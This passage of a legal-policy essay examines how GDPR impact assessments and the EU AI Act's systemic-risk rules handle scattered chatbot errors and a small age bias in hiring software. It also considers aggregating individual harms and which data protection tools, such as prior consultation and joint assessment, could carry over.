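In a systemic assessment, the accusation would be one error among billions of answers, and scattered hallucinations probably do not meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A newer model that made such errors half as often would not help the man.

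The case might still reach the AI Office through the separate duty to report serious incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of victims. A breach of the GDPR's accuracy rule could arguably qualify.

### A small bias across ten million applications

Suppose the supermarket's software is slightly biased against older applicants. It invites 10% of younger applicants to an interview but only 9.8% of equally qualified older ones. If half of the chain's 10,000 applicants are older, together they lose about ten interviews a year. But each one's chance of an interview falls by only one in 500, too little for anyone to notice or complain about.

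The chain's DPIA would probably miss the bias too. By the statistical standards used for the port study, the number of applicants needed in each age group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.098 × 0.902) / 0.002² ≈ 350,000

The chain has 5,000 applicants in each group. But if 2,000 employers of the same size use the software, their ten million older applicants together lose 20,000 interviews a year. Anyone with the combined figures could easily detect the bias.

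A systemic assessment should reveal this bias, but it might not. The model's provider would have to link the bias to the model's advanced capabilities, which is one of the difficulties with treating discrimination as a systemic risk. The provider would also need to know who got interviews, which only the employers know.

The result also depends on which event the assessor considers. Gasiola and colleagues note that the probability of harm can be low for a single interaction with an AI system and high for a year of interactions. The chance that a given older applicant loses an interview because of the bias is 0.2%, but the chance that at least one of the chain's 5,000 older applicants does is practically 100% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰⁰). A chain that wants to report a low risk can choose the first figure. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations.

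Their preferred method, which starts with severity, could also miss the bias. An assessor who judges severity by the harm to one applicant may set the risk aside as minor before anyone counts the applicants. The assessor would keep the risk if they considered the harm to all ten million.

### Can individual risks be added up?

The small bias is a collective harm that an assessor can calculate as a sum:

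H = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

where H is the total expected harm, pᵢ the probability that person i suffers harm and sᵢ its severity for that person. Supporters of this approach can argue that fundamental rights belong to individuals, so any violation must have individual victims. Courts sometimes even put a price on the harm. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred. The same harm to a million people would come to €400 million. DPIAs also take some account of numbers, since the scale of the processing is one of the nine criteria.

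Palumbo draws on research about group privacy and dispersed harm to argue that the risks of complex technologies cannot be properly measured by looking only at individual cases. Damage to the social systems on which rights depend can matter even when no single person can show much loss. He bases this on distributive justice, which concerns how a society distributes opportunities and risks. A duty based on distributive justice is owed to the public as well as to individuals.

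Adding up individual harms can underestimate the total harm, as with facial recognition at a demonstration. If the cameras deter one of 1,000 protesters, that person misses the protest and the others hardly notice. If they deter 900, the protest collapses, and the 100 who came lose most of what they came for. The severity for each person depends on how many others stay away, so multiplying the harm of one absence by 900 gives far too low an estimate.

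A defender of the sum can reply that the assessor should use the right severities, including the loss to the 100. This is correct, but the assessor then needs a theory of how protests succeed and can no longer examine people one at a time. The disagreement is therefore more about whether an assessor can find the harm by starting from individuals than about who ultimately suffers.

A sum also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A loss of 20,000 interviews matters more if it falls entirely on a minority of 40,000 people than if it is spread over ten million.

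The EDPB's template has little space for such effects. To judge proportionality, a controller compares the impacts on data subjects with the benefits "for the data subject and collectively". A city that wants to film demonstrations could therefore count safer streets as a benefit, but it would have no obvious place to record the damage to public protest.

### What the AI Act could borrow

Consultation before release would fill a gap in the AI Act, which lets a provider release a model without waiting for the AI Office to read its report. The AI Office could then object before the public had access to the model or anyone had downloaded its weights. But the full 14 weeks allowed under the GDPR would be a long delay, because the length of task that models can handle nearly doubles in that time at METR's estimated rate.

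The trigger for consulting the authority would also have to be different. Under Article 36 GDPR, a controller consults the authority only if it concludes that a high risk remains, so a controller that rates its own safeguards too highly can avoid consultation. An AI provider would have the same incentive to overrate its safeguards. A better trigger would be one the provider cannot easily dispute, such as a model reaching a new risk tier or the planned publication of its weights.

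The AI Act could also require providers to seek the views of those affected. The Code mentions community consultations as one possible source of information but does not require them. A provider could ask trade unions about recruitment, or hospital staff how much they check a model's summaries, rather than trying to consult all 450 million people in the Union. Consultation would help less with the risk of biological weapons, because a provider could not safely share the details. Experience with the GDPR suggests that a duty to consult only "where appropriate" is too weak.

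The necessity test would not transfer well to general-purpose models. A supermarket that uses software to select cashiers can ask whether a questionnaire would find good ones just as well. A general-purpose model has no single purpose for which to compare it with a less intrusive alternative. The concept of a data subject would not transfer either, because a hospital patient whose operation is cancelled after a cyberattack may have no data in the model that helped the attacker.

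Joint assessment, a less familiar part of data protection law, might help employers detect the small bias. Recital 92 of the GDPR describes a single DPIA covering several controllers that plan to introduce a common application across an industry. If 70 of the 2,000 employers pooled their results, they would have 350,000 applicants in each age group, which is enough to detect the bias.
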